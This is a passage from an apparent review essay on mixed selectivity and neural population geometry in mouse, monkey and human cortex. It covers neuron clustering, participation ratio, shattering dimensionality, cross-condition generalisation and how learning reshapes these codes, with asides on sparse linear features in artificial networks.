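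A weakness of this analysis is that the regression contains the eight variables but no products of them, so a neuron's eight sensitivities miss interactions between variables. The conjunction neuron would look like an ordinary sum neuron. To avoid relying on the regression, the researchers repeated the test with average firing rates in 16 conditions, which combined two values each of the block, the stimulus side, the contrast and the amount of whisker movement. These averages include interactions, and clustering declined along the hierarchy almost exactly as before, with a correlation of −0.62.

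### Types on a larger scale

To check that the test was sensitive enough to find types, the researchers pooled neurons from several neighbouring regions that had each shown no clustering. Clusters now appeared in the somatomotor group of regions, which scored about 7 standard deviations above the random clouds, in the medial group, at about 5, and in the cortex as a whole. Neurons within each region are very diverse, but they tend to share something that distinguishes them from neurons elsewhere. Posani compares this to maps of how people vote, which show clear clusters from a distance but are mixed up close.

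In the prefrontal regions, by contrast, neurons were no more clustered than a random cloud of points, even when the researchers pooled the regions. That makes the prefrontal cortex one of the clearest cases of category-free mixing in the mouse, at least during this task.

Stefano Fusi, one of the study's senior authors and a member of the group behind the 2013 analysis, wants neuroscientists to stop picturing the brain as a machine in which each gear has "an exact purpose that we can attach a label to". He makes this case in *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, a press release from his own institute, the Zuckerman Institute at Columbia. He thinks specialised neurons exist but are exceptions.

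Neurons come in many biological types, which differ in their genes and connections. Posani and colleagues suggest two reasons these types might not show up as clumps. A neuron's type may not be directly reflected in how it responds to task variables, or the types may shade into one another. Anne Churchland, a neuroscientist who co-wrote the 2014 study of rats and helped collect the mouse data, told The Transmitter that a loosely structured brain would also be easier to organize, because axons would not need precise targets.

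### How types limit dimensionality

If all the neurons of a type are identical, they act like one big neuron, and k types can produce at most k dimensions. Posani and colleagues worked out what happens when the neurons of a type also differ from one another. They measured dimensionality by the participation ratio:

PR = (sum of the variances along all axes)² ÷ (sum of the squared variances)

The participation ratio is n if the conditions spread out equally along n axes, and close to 1 if they spread out mostly along one. For example, two axes with variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, whereas a count of axes would give 2. The participation ratio is stricter than a count because weak interactions add little to it.

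For k types at random positions in the cloud and M conditions, they derived the ceiling

PR_max = M × k(1 + σ²)² ÷ (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²)

where σ² is the variance between neurons of the same type, relative to the variance between the centres of the types. With 16 conditions and three types of identical neurons (σ² = 0), the ceiling is 48/20 = 2.4. If neurons of the same type vary as much as the centres do (σ² = 1), it rises to 192/29, or about 6.6. So having types costs a population many dimensions only if the neurons within each type are nearly alike.

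In the recordings, regions with weaker clustering did have a higher participation ratio, and the ratio rose along the cortical hierarchy. The formula predicted the measured values fairly well. Across regions, the slope relating predicted and measured values was 1.03 (standard error 0.28), where 1 would be perfect. The formula gives the highest participation ratio that randomly placed types allow, so this suggests that the regions were about as high-dimensional as their clustering permitted.

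### Separability, corrected for what a region encodes

We can't infer from a high participation ratio what a linear readout can do. The researchers tested this directly with balanced splits, which divide the conditions into two groups of equal size. The average accuracy of a linear readout over all such splits is the population's shattering dimensionality. Posani and colleagues use the same name for the share of splits on which the readout is at least 65 per cent accurate in trials it was not trained on.

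A region that received no information about contrast would fail every split that depends on contrast, however well it arranged the information it did have. To compare regions fairly, the researchers tested whether a readout could tell each pair of the 16 conditions apart. They merged conditions it could not distinguish, and repeated this until it could distinguish all the remaining ones. This left between 5 conditions, in the touch area for the nose, and 16, in the secondary motor cortex, and the number tended to rise along the hierarchy.

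They then tested 200 random splits of the remaining conditions in each region. In almost every region, including the primary sensory ones, the readout reached 65 per cent on more than 90 per cent of the splits. The researchers conclude that all regions represent the conditions they encode with the highest possible dimensionality, and the abstract of the 2026 talk calls their separability maximal.

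The correction does not guarantee this result. If four conditions lie along a line, for example, a readout can tell any two of them apart, but it can make only one of the three balanced splits perfectly, the one that cuts the line in the middle.

The 65 per cent threshold is rather lenient, however. On the other two splits of the line, a readout can still get three of the four conditions right, which is 75 per cent. The same is true of codes without interactions. If a region encoded four two-valued variables without noise or interactions, a linear readout could make only 52 of the 6,435 balanced splits of the 16 conditions perfectly. But it could do partly well on many more. Even if it had to say whether an odd number of the four variables were at their higher value, it could be right in 11 of the 16 conditions, or 69 per cent, by firing when at most one of them was. (This is the four-variable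 version of XOR.)

Real recordings are noisy, which makes 65 per cent much harder to reach. The result is therefore good evidence that a simple downstream cell could get useful information about nearly any grouping of the conditions from nearly any region, but weaker evidence that each region contains the full set of interaction terms. The 2013 estimate was stricter, since it counted a classification only if the readout got every condition right.

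If high separability is this common, it may be little evidence of special demands on the prefrontal cortex. Posani and colleagues point out that random nonlinear connections already produce it, so a brain may have it from the start. They also propose that the cortex needs it everywhere because its regions have many connections back to themselves. A network of this kind has to combine its current state with new input to reach the right next state, as in the example of the rule and the tone. They think that in an artificial network that passes activity in one direction through a series of layers, high dimensionality is important in the last layer but not strictly necessary in earlier ones. If they are right, their findings in the cortex give little reason to expect maximal mixing in the middle layers of such a network.

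### What one mouse task leaves open

The mice in these recordings had practised a single, fairly simple task, often for longer than they needed to learn it. Posani and colleagues regard this as the study's main limitation. They cite work by Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues in which artificial recurrent networks needed distinct types of neuron for complex tasks but not for simple ones. If brains are similar, the absence of types in these recordings may reflect the simplicity of the task more than a general property of the cortex.

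The monkeys in the 2013 study had to remember two objects in order and switch between two ways of using the memory, whereas the mice followed one rule throughout and could see the stimulus they were responding to. Both species have regions that anatomists call prefrontal, but they dispute whether mice have any counterpart to area 46, where the monkeys' neurons were. So the mouse results can't show that the monkeys' neurons lacked types, or that they would lack them in a harder task. The rat orbitofrontal results suggest that types may appear in frontal areas when an animal has to judge confidence and reward. Fusi told The Transmitter that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, real-world situations, where neuromodulators play a larger role. His group is now working with researchers at Caltech to test whether human neurons show the same pattern.

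A more recent study suggests there is some order in the prefrontal cortex. Rediff's *Unlocking Brain's Flexibility* (2026), a news report, describes clusters of prefrontal neurons that perform the same computation in different tasks, while the information they store can range from sensory input to a plan of action. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the mouse results. If a group of neurons is defined by its function of storing information, and what it stores depends on the task, a test that sorts neurons by their sensitivity to task variables within one task could easily miss it.

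### Why the absence of types does not rule out feature directions

If the prefrontal cortex of monkeys turned out to be completely category-free, that would rule out the simplest kind of short description, a list of a few neuron types. The sparse linear view could still hold, because it concerns directions in activation space, and a population can have clean directions without having types. In the second population in the table above, for example, the neurons form a single random cloud, but scent and fruit each have their own direction, and a linear readout can recover either one.

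Posani and colleagues describe the same possibility for networks that work in several contexts. Such a network may have a separate group of neurons for each context, so that activity in different contexts is at right angles. Another network may have a rotated version of this arrangement, with the same geometry but possibly no clusters of neurons. A researcher looking only for types could find them in the first network but not in the second, although a list of directions would describe both equally well.

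Finding types would not be enough to support the sparse linear view either. A population with one type of neuron for each of the monkeys' 24 conditions would be perfectly categorical, but each type would only identify a single condition. The test for reusable features is cross-condition generalisation, which can't be inferred from the shape of the cloud of neurons or from a high separability score. Posani and colleagues note that a population can separate its conditions in nearly every possible way and still arrange them so that a readout generalises to new ones.

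## Whether mixed codes keep variables on reusable directions

If a feature means the same thing everywhere, its direction should stay the same when other features change. In the mouse example, swapping a banana scent for a strawberry scent should shift the population's activity the same way whichever fruit is on the ground. Pure and linear mixed neurons guarantee this, but interaction terms make the shift depend on the fruit. Kaufman and colleagues count this among the disadvantages of nonlinear mixing, because a readout trained on a variable in one context may fail in another. A prefrontal population with strong interactions might therefore encode every task variable without giving any of them a direction that stays the same across contexts.

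How much damage the interactions do depends on their size, which a count of dimensions doesn't reveal.

### Testing a readout on conditions it never saw

Cross-condition generalisation tests a readout on conditions it did not see in training. An ordinary decoding test holds out only single trials, so the readout has already seen every condition. If each coloured shape evoked an unrelated pattern of activity, a readout could pass the ordinary test and still be at chance on the cross-condition test. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) call a variable abstract if its readout generalises significantly better than it would if the conditions were at random positions in activity space.

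The formula for the mouse example, r = w1·a + w2·b + w3·ab, shows what generalisation requires. Suppose that w1, w2 and w3 are at right angles to one another, and train a readout of the scent (a) using only trials with a strawberry on the ground (b = +1). The two training conditions are

strawberry scent: w1 + w2 + w3

banana scent: −w1 + w2 − w3

The two training conditions differ by 2(w1 + w3), so the readout's weights point along w1 + w3. The best threshold is zero because w2 is at right angles to these weights and adds nothing to the weighted sum. The sums for the two conditions are |w1|² + |w3|² and −(|w1|² + |w3|²), where |w1| is the length of w1.

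Now put a banana on the ground (b = −1). The response to a strawberry scent becomes w1 − w2 − w3, and the readout's total is

(w1 + w3)·(w1 − w2 − w3) = |w1|² − |w3|²

A banana scent gives the same total with the opposite sign, so the readout gets the scent right if w1 is longer than w3. While a strawberry was the only fruit, "the breath smells of strawberry" and "scent and fruit match" were true on exactly the same trials, so the readout learned a blend of the two. With a banana on the ground, one is true when the other is false, and the answer depends on which signal is stronger.

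If w1 and w3 are equally long, the total is zero and the readout fails. If w3 is longer, the readout gives the wrong scent. But if w1 has length 1 and w3 has length 0.5, the total is 0.75, compared with 1.25 in training. The readout still works, and the interaction term still keeps the four conditions from lying in one plane, so another readout can compute XOR.

Shattering dimensionality measures this second ability as the average accuracy of a linear readout over all balanced splits. Four conditions have three balanced splits: by scent, by fruit, and by whether the two match. Only the split by match needs the interaction term.

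Noise determines whether a population can have both abilities. The table gives the accuracy of two readouts when w1 has length 1 and the noise has the same standard deviation in every direction. One is the scent readout from above, tested with the new fruit. The other uses the direction w3 to detect whether scent and fruit match.

| Length of w3 | Scent, new fruit (noise 0.25) | Match (noise 0.25) | Scent, new fruit (noise 1) | Match (noise 1) |
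|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | 84% | 82% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 98% | 75% | 69% |
| 0.75 | 92% | 99.9% | 64% | 77% |
| 1 | 50% | over 99.9% | 50% | 84% |

A moderate interaction is enough for both readouts to do well when there is little noise, but with more noise, improving one worsens the other. Bernardi and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with three variables. They placed eight conditions at the corners of a cube in a 100-dimensional space and moved each corner in a random direction. At low noise, cross-condition generalisation and shattering dimensionality could both be close to 1, but when the noise was five times as strong, increasing one gradually reduced the other.

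Results also depend on which conditions the readout is trained on. Bernardi and colleagues average over all possible choices, including some that are uninformative. With four conditions at the corners of a flat square and no interaction, a scent readout trained on two opposite corners can't separate scent from fruit, because both differ between those corners. It therefore performs at chance on the other two. This happens for two of the four possible choices, so the average is 75 per cent even though scent has a fixed direction. For the match split, the average is zero, because the readout always learns a direction that gives the wrong answer in the remaining conditions. With eight conditions at the corners of a cube and three training conditions on each side, the score is 100 per cent for each of the three variables that define the cube.

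They also use a more direct measure, the parallelism score. In the mouse example, it is the cosine of the angle between the change caused by the scent when a strawberry is on the ground (w1 + w3) and the change when a banana is (w1 − w3). A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. If w1 and w3 are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 0.5, the score is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6.

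### How often neurons fire

*The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) describes a range of codes, from random patterns, which separate conditions well but generalise poorly, to one-dimensional codes, which keep only what the task's output needs. The position of a randomly connected population in this range depends partly on how often its neurons fire.

In *The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization-discrimination trade-off*, Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) modelled neurons that mix several sources of information through random connections. These neurons must respond differently to similar inputs that call for different behaviour (discrimination), and consistently to noisy versions of the same input (generalisation). The fraction of inputs each neuron responds to controls the balance between the two. The best fraction depends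 on the task, but it was close to a tenth in all the realistic situations they analysed.

Generalising over noise is easier than generalising to new conditions, but a simple version of such a network shows that the firing fraction matters for both. Suppose that each scent and each fruit sends every neuron an input of random strength, drawn from the same bell curve, and that a neuron fires when the sum of its two inputs exceeds a threshold. For a large population, one can then calculate how strong the interaction is compared with the separate effect of the scent:

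| Share of inputs to which a neuron responds | \|w3\|² ÷ \|w1\|² |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.76 |

Rarer firing makes the interaction relatively stronger, because a neuron with a high threshold fires only when the right scent and fruit occur together. But the ratio approaches 1, where generalisation fails, only when firing becomes extremely rare. When firing is as rare as one in ten, the scent readout's total with a new fruit is still half of |w1|². So even completely random mixing leaves each variable with a partly reusable direction, and one cannot argue against sparse linear features simply by assuming that diverse interactions destroy such directions.

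### Monkeys in two hidden contexts

Bernardi and colleagues recorded from two monkeys doing a task in which an important variable was never visible. On each trial, the monkey held down a button and saw one of four fractal images for half a second. It then had to release the button for two of the images and keep holding it for the other two. A correct response earned a drink for two of the images. For the other two, it only let the monkey avoid a pause and a repeat of the trial.

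After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning. Every image now called for the opposite action, and two of the four changed whether they earned a drink. Each set of rules is a context. (A coloured frame revealed the context on a tenth of trials, which the researchers left out of the analysis.)

Four images in two contexts make eight conditions. Each condition is also one combination of three binary variables: the context, the correct action, and the value (whether a correct response earns a drink). The correct action for each image reverses between contexts, so it is the XOR of the context and the pair the image belongs to. To choose it, the brain must somewhere compute an interaction between the two.

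The monkeys seemed to know that the rules for all the images changed together. They usually responded incorrectly to the first image after a switch. Once they had experienced the change with one or more images, they did better than chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context, and soon reached about 90 per cent correct.

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Eight conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, three of which correspond to context, value and action. For each split, the researchers trained a readout to distinguish the groups using three conditions from each, then tested it on the remaining two.

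They looked at two periods of 0.9 seconds. The first ended just before the neurons could respond to a new image, so value and action there refer to the previous trial. The second began 0.1 seconds after the image appeared, and value and action refer to the current trial. The table shows which variables generalised to new conditions:

| | Hippocampus | Dorsolateral prefrontal | Anterior cingulate |
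|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the image** | | | |
| Context | yes | yes | yes |
| Value | yes | yes | yes |
| Action | no | yes | yes |
| Shattering dimensionality | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| **After the image** | | | |
| Context | yes | no | very weakly |
| Value | yes | yes | yes |
| Action | yes | yes | yes |
| Shattering dimensionality | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Before the image appeared, the two prefrontal areas kept all three variables on reusable directions. In the anterior cingulate cortex, for example, decoding of the context was about 90 per cent accurate in the ordinary test and about 80 per cent accurate on new conditions.

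After the image appeared, a decoder trained on every condition could also read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 per cent accuracy, but a decoder tested on conditions left out of its training performed at chance. The area still encoded the context, but not along a common direction across conditions. The change came around the time the monkey had to combine the context with the image to choose an action. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that nonlinear mixing of context and image might explain this, but the decision happened too fast for them to analyse that moment separately.

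These reusable directions did not come from a few specialised neurons. Neurons that responded to only one variable were rare. When Bernardi and colleagues removed the most specialised neurons from the data, generalisation declined about as fast as when they removed the neurons with the largest weights, specialised or not. We would expect this from the rotation argument.

### What else stayed decodable

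If context, value and action had only separate effects, the eight conditions would sit at the corners of a right-angled or slanted box. A linear readout could then make only 7 of the 35 balanced splits perfectly, even without noise. In the recordings, nearly all 35 could be decoded above chance.

That alone doesn't prove there were interactions, since a readout can partly succeed on a split it cannot make perfectly. The researchers therefore simulated populations without interactions. They put the eight conditions at the corners of a box, chose side lengths that reproduced the measured generalisation of the three variables, and added noise. In 100 simulations per area, the shattering dimensionality never reached the measured value. The gap was more than ten times the standard deviation of the simulated values, both before and after the image.

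The simulated noise was equally strong in every direction, but real noise may not be. Noise that is stronger in some directions can tilt a readout and lower its accuracy on new conditions, so the simulated boxes may not match the real populations exactly. However, only a large mismatch would explain such a wide gap, and the monkeys' task required an interaction regardless of the noise.

The interactions were probably smaller than the separate effects, at least before the image appeared. At that time, a method that counts only the axes along which activity varies more than noise gave a low dimensionality, although the shattering dimensionality was already above 0.7. As in the example with lengths 1 and 0.5, a few large directions can account for most of the activity while smaller ones still let a readout make many other distinctions. A short dictionary judged by how much activity it reconstructs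 might therefore look nearly complete but miss these distinctions.

Bernardi and colleagues also trained a small artificial network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were greater than 4. Of the 35 ways to split the eight digits into two groups of four, only these two generalised to new digits in the network's last hidden layer. A linear readout could still make all 35 splits with high accuracy, and the shattering dimensionality was 0.96. Ordinary training had produced reusable directions for the two reported variables while keeping distinctions the task did not require.

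### Whether the monkeys relied on the geometry

Before the image appeared, decoding of the context generalised less well on trials where the monkey went on to make a mistake. The drop was 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex, and all three drops were statistically significant. Ordinary decoding of the context did not change significantly. Bernardi and colleagues take this as a sign that behaviour depends on how the conditions are arranged as well as on whether the information is present.

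Ordinary decoding also got worse before mistakes, by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053, which in the two prefrontal areas is almost as much as generalisation did. These drops were not significant because the uncertainty was about three times as large. The data therefore show that the context, including its reusable part, was represented less reliably before a mistake, but not that generalisation suffered more than ordinary decoding. In the 2013 study, the readouts for single objects were unaffected by mistakes and the interactions seemed to weaken, so errors may well arise differently in different tasks.

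The monkeys' inferences also don't strictly require a reusable direction for the context, because, as the researchers point out, a monkey could in principle memorise a large table of possible trial sequences. The "new conditions" were new only to the readout, since the monkeys had practised all eight many times. Bernardi and colleagues assume that a readout's success on unseen conditions predicts how an animal would cope with situations that are new to it, but they did not test this.

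### The human hippocampus

Recordings from well-practised monkeys can't show how reusable directions arise, but Courellis and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in people as they learned a similar task. The recordings covered more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas of 17 epilepsy patients, who had electrodes implanted to monitor their seizures. The correct response to each image (left or right) and its reward (5 or 25 cents) depended on a hidden context that switched without warning.

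*The shape of our thoughts* describes how neural activity changed when patients could correctly infer the new rules after a switch. In those sessions, hippocampal neurons represented the context, and readouts of the context and the images generalised to new conditions above chance. The same geometry appeared whether patients had worked out the rules themselves or the researchers had explained them. An instruction can apparently rearrange a population's activity within a session, without the long training that the monkeys had.

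But the effect appeared only in the hippocampus. The other areas recorded included the medial frontal cortex, where one might have expected results like those from the monkeys' anterior cingulate. The discrepancy could reflect a difference between species or between long practice and quick learning. Doctors also place such electrodes where they suspect seizures begin, and the researchers don't name the lateral prefrontal cortex among the areas recorded. The study therefore supports reusable directions in human neurons, but doesn't show whether neurons in the human counterpart of area 46 have them.

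The study also compared sessions in which patients succeeded with sessions in which they did not. They may have been more alert or motivated in the successful sessions, so the link to inference is still a correlation.

Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, found a similar result in a less restrictive task. They recorded hippocampal neurons while people used a joystick to chase virtual prey. The neurons had mixed responses to the positions of the player, the prey and a predator, and to where the player was looking. The geometry of these responses still allowed generalisation across position and gaze. The variables in this task changed continuously, so reusable directions can arise outside two-by-two designs.

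### The human lateral prefrontal cortex

The most relevant human study of the prefrontal cortex is *Task structure tailors the geometry of neural representations* (Bhandari, Keglovits and colleagues, 2025). It used brain scans to test whether the lateral prefrontal cortex has one high-dimensional code that serves any task or a different geometry for each. The researchers trained 94 people on two tasks and scanned 20 of those who did well, for about 2,000 trials per task over ten days.

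In both tasks, people sorted eight kinds of stimuli into two categories. Each stimulus combined two visual features, such as a child's or an adult's face and an indoor or outdoor scene, with a spoken word. In the flat task, the category followed an XOR rule that required both visual features and the word. In the hierarchical task, the word indicated which one of the two visual features determined the category. People took an average of 1,416 trials to learn the flat task, compared with 409 for the hierarchical task.

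If the cortex used one general code, the geometry should have been about the same in both tasks. Instead, Bhandari and colleagues found a different one in each, with an intermediate number of dimensions:

- In the flat task, one axis separated the two response categories in a way that generalised over the stimuli. Within each category, the stimuli had a high-dimensional arrangement.
- In the hierarchical task, one axis separated the two contexts set by the word. Within each context, the arrangement was low-dimensional. The relevant visual feature had a direction that generalised, and the irrelevant one was compressed.

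How far activity varied along these main axes from trial to trial was also related to how people performed.

Both results combine reusable directions with additional structure, much like the monkey recordings. But functional magnetic resonance imaging measures blood-oxygen changes in small blocks of tissue, each containing many neurons. If neighbouring neurons respond to different combinations of variables, these combination-specific responses largely cancel out in the average. The scans can therefore make a population look lower-dimensional than it is, and the compression in the hierarchical task may not hold for single neurons. It is harder to attribute the high dimensionality in the flat task to this averaging.

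The tasks differed in structure, but people also learned the flat task first, made more errors in it during scanning (14 per cent compared with 8) and responded more slowly. The journal's editors call the evidence solid but think the study should have included visual areas for comparison and controlled for these differences in behaviour. Without those areas, it is hard to know how much of the geometry is specific to the prefrontal cortex.

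### When an interaction becomes a feature

Some of the variables that generalised in these experiments are themselves combinations of other variables. In the monkeys' task, the action is the XOR of the context and the image pair, and it generalised in all three brain areas after the image appeared. In the flat task, the response category is an XOR of stimulus features, and it had its own axis in the scans.

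This gives some support to the defence that an interaction term is just another feature. The combination that determined the response had a direction, and a readout trained to find it in some conditions also worked in others. That would not have happened if the population had only stored each condition separately.

The best evidence against reusable directions is how the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex encodes context after the image appears. A dictionary with a single direction for context would describe activity in that area well just before the image appeared but fail within the next second. A defender of the sparse-feature hypothesis could replace that direction with separate ones for combinations of context and image, but the dictionary would then be closer to a list of conditions.

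The interactions that raise the shattering dimensionality are also hard to reduce to a short list of meaningful variables. With the overall average removed, eight conditions can span seven dimensions. Context, value and action account for three, and their products account for the other four. The product of context and action has a simple meaning, because it identifies the pair to which the image belongs, but the product of all three variables is much harder to describe naturally.

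Reusable directions can grow with practice, as Wójcik and colleagues found for context when they recorded from monkeys during learning. But all these experiments tested a handful of variables that the researchers chose and that had a value on every trial. They support the brain's equivalent of the weak linear hypothesis, that some meaningful variables have directions of their own. They don't show that such variables are sparse, or that a list of them would account for everything the population contributes to behaviour.

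## How learning and efficiency change the code

Recordings from monkeys that already know their tasks can't show whether mixed selectivity is the final form of a learned code or a stage before a simpler one. If it is a stage, a population's activity could at first depend on strong interactions among everything the animal sees and later vary along a few meaningful directions.

### Learning an XOR rule from the first session

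Wójcik and colleagues recorded from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two macaques, starting with their first session on a new task. On each trial, a blue or green circle appeared, followed by a square or a diamond. Blue followed by a square and green followed by a diamond brought a reward, and the other two combinations did not, so the reward was the XOR of colour and shape. The shapes were also either narrow or broad, which did not affect the reward.

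The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, and looking away ended the trial. As training went on, they increasingly looked away on trials that would not bring a reward, which showed that they had learned which trials were rewarded.

The researchers moved the electrodes before every session to find new cells, and recorded 376 neurons in this first experiment. They divided the sessions into four stages of learning. Because each stage contains different neurons, the study shows changes in the population rather than in individual cells.

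They compared the recordings with two models, which differ in how sensitive the neurons are to colour, to shape and to their interaction:

| | Random model | Minimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivities | random, equally strong on average for all three | interaction only |
| Dimensions | 3 | 1 |
| Colour and shape | decodable | not decodable |
| XOR | decodable | decodable |
| XOR readout on new conditions | at chance | as good as on old ones |

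The random model is more extreme than a typical network with random connections. Its interaction between variables is as strong as their separate effects, so the readout performs at chance. Random connections usually produce a weaker interaction and leave each variable with a direction that can be partly reused.

In the first stage, the neurons' sensitivities were statistically indistinguishable from the random model. By the fourth, they had clearly moved away from it towards the minimal model. Decoding of colour, shape and width became less accurate, while decoding of the XOR did not change significantly. Shattering dimensionality also fell. The first principal component, the axis along which the average responses varied most, accounted for 46.6 per cent of the variance in the first stage and 58.1 per cent in the last.

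The population had moved only part of the way towards the minimal model. If the neurons had followed that model exactly and without noise, the first component would have accounted for all of the variance. The evidence is strong for the drop in shape decoding (P < 0.001) but modest for the drops in colour (P = 0.029) and width (P = 0.032), which were significant in one-sided tests but probably would not have been in two-sided ones.

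### The direction that remained

Three binary variables allow seven directions, and learning strengthened one relative to the others. The population increasingly used this one linear feature, which has a clear meaning in the task: whether a given colour and shape together predict a reward. This should encourage anyone who hopes to describe a network with a short list of features.

The surviving feature is a nonlinear combination of colour and shape, the kind of term that makes a neuron's selectivity "nonlinear mixed". Its average over the shapes is the same for blue as for green, and its average over the colours is the same for a square as for a diamond. A researcher who labelled directions by the individual stimuli that activate them would miss this one, although it is easy to name once one knows the rule.

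This result may have a simpler explanation. In the first experiment, the XOR was the same as the expected reward, so the direction might reflect a reward signal, or preparation for a movement, that reached the prefrontal cortex from elsewhere. Wójcik and colleagues ran a second experiment to address this possibility.

### New colours for an old rule

The second experiment mixed trials using two new colours, pink and khaki, with trials using the old ones. One new colour followed the same rule as blue, and the other followed the same rule as green. The researchers use "context" to mean the rule a colour signals and "stimulus set" to mean the pair it belongs to, old or new. They looked mainly at the half-second before the shape appeared, when the monkey could not yet know whether a reward was coming.

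Only the context mattered to the task. With training, decoding became less accurate for the stimulus set and for its interaction with the context, but stayed equally accurate for the context itself. At first, many neurons mainly distinguished new colours from old ones, which the researchers attributed to novelty. In the second stage the neurons' sensitivities looked random, and in the third and fourth they moved towards a code for context alone.

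Context also came to be encoded along a direction shared by the two sets of colours. In the first stage, a neuron's preference for one context with the old colours did not predict its preference with the new ones (r = −0.15, not significantly different from zero). By the fourth stage, the two preferences were correlated (r = 0.37). A readout trained to distinguish the contexts with one set of colours got better at distinguishing them with the other, and by the end it did about as well as an ordinary readout could.

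With a correlation of 0.37, one preference accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variance in the other. A readout can still generalise this well because noise in the estimates for single neurons lowers the correlation, whereas the readout pools many neurons and averages out much of the noise.

Early in training, describing this population would require one direction for "blue or green rule, old colours" and another for "blue or green rule, new colours". Later, a single direction is enough for both. This is direct evidence that practice can reduce the number of features, and the reward can't explain the change. A readout of the XOR, by contrast, generalised across the colour sets from the start, which the researchers suggest is because both sets used the same shapes.

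Shape remained decodable throughout the second experiment, however, so the population's activity did not shrink to a single direction. The neurons' preferences for shape also became more alike across the two sets (r rose from 0.15 to 0.48).

### Why the 2013 recordings looked different

In the 2013 experiment, neural activity in well-trained monkeys had as many dimensions as the experiment could detect, and fewer before errors. This is odd if learning reduces dimensionality. Wójcik and colleagues think the difference in training explains it. Their monkeys saw the whole task in the first session and did no other task for five weeks. Other laboratories usually teach a complex task in parts, or alternate between tasks in blocks. A variable that is irrelevant in one block may then become relevant again in the next, so it is useful to keep representing it. In Wójcik and colleagues' task, width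 never became relevant. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that high dimensionality helps prevent interference when an animal has to switch between conflicting tasks.

The 2013 task fits this description, since the monkeys alternated between recognition and recall. It also had much less irrelevant information to discard than the XOR task, which ultimately required only one yes/no distinction. Both objects and their order mattered on every trial of the 2013 task, so even a population that had discarded everything irrelevant would have needed to tell the 12 object sequences apart.

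The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training some monkeys on a whole task and others on its parts. The two studies also used different animals, tasks and ways of measuring dimensionality.

### Mixing before and after training

A larger set of recordings gave less clear-cut results. *Emergence of Non-Linear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training* (Dang, Jaffe and colleagues, 2020) compared neurons from six monkeys before and after training. At first, the monkeys only watched two stimuli appear one after the other. Some later learned to report whether the two matched, in location in one task and in shape in another.

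The researchers asked whether each neuron's response to the second stimulus depended on its location or shape, on whether it matched the first, and on the interaction of the two. These are the shares of neurons with a significant interaction:

| Task | Period | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | second stimulus | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| Location | delay after it | 2.8% | 6.2% |
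| Shape | second stimulus | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| Shape | delay after it | 4.2% | 4.6% |

Nonlinear mixing rose only in the location task. The overall rise was modest and concentrated in a middle part of the upper prefrontal cortex, where the share of neurons with nonlinear mixing went from 8.2 to 21.8 per cent. The test had a significance threshold of 0.05, so about 5 per cent of neurons should pass by chance. Most of the figures in the table are close to 5 per cent, and only the 12.3 per cent figure is far above it.

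Mixed selectivity wasn't much more common when the task was harder. When the monkeys had to match both location and shape, 4.4 per cent of neurons had a significant interaction between shape and match while the second stimulus was on the screen, compared with 4.1 per cent when only shape mattered. The interactions were about as strong on error trials as on correct ones, though Dang and colleagues caution that they had few error trials and little power to detect a difference.

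Besides studying the XOR rule, Wójcik and colleagues reanalysed recordings of a shape-matching task from the laboratory of Christos Constantinidis, the senior author of the 2020 study. They found that learning again moved the neurons towards the minimal model. These recordings probably overlap with those in the 2020 study, since both groups trace their data to the same 2011 publication. The datasets are not identical, though, because the reanalysis used four monkeys, whereas the 2020 study had shape data from five monkeys before training and two after.

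Wójcik and colleagues found that training brought neurons closer to a pure interaction, while Dang and colleagues found that it did not increase interactions, although both studied the same task and probably some of the same cells. The results differ largely because the two groups chose different variables. "Match" is the negation of the XOR of the first and second stimuli. Dang and colleagues treated it as a variable in its own right, so they counted a neuron that responds only to a match as purely selective. Wójcik and colleagues used the two stimuli as variables, so the same neuron has only an interaction term in their analysis. The "match" neuron in the mouse example is ambiguous in the same way.

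Seen this way, the results for shape agree fairly well. In the delay after the second shape, the share of purely selective neurons rose from 9.0 to 22.6 per cent. Some of these neurons responded to the shape and not to the match, but other analyses of the laboratory's recordings suggest that the match signal grew. In *Incorporation of new information into prefrontal cortical activity after learning*, Meyers, Qi and Constantinidis (2012) found a large increase in task-relevant information after training. *Anterior-posterior gradient of plasticity in primate prefrontal cortex* describes a growing difference between responses to matching and non-matching locations.

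In the location task, the estimated dimensionality during the second stimulus rose from 5.7 to 10.3 with training, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that learning simply shrinks the code. For shape, it stayed at 2.7. The method counts only dimensions that help predict trials left out of the fit, so stronger responses could raise the estimate even if their arrangement stayed the same. Or learning may add dimensions in some tasks and remove them in others.

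Learning can produce mixed selectivity in mice, too. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* compared trained mice with untrained ones that ran through the same maze and saw the same cues, and found that mixed neurons in the posterior cortex emerged through learning. As in the monkeys, learning added a combination that the task required (here the XOR of two cues) but that merely running through the maze did not.

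### Why low firing rates favour separate neurons

Wójcik and colleagues derived the minimal model by working out which sensitivities make the XOR easiest to read out while keeping total firing low. They found that neurons should respond only to the XOR. They also trained artificial networks of 400 units on the task. Without a penalty on firing, the networks kept random mixed selectivity, and with a strong penalty they converged on the minimal model. Because the networks received the XOR as one of their inputs, these results show that a penalty on firing removes signals the output doesn't need, but not that it leads a network to discover the right combination.

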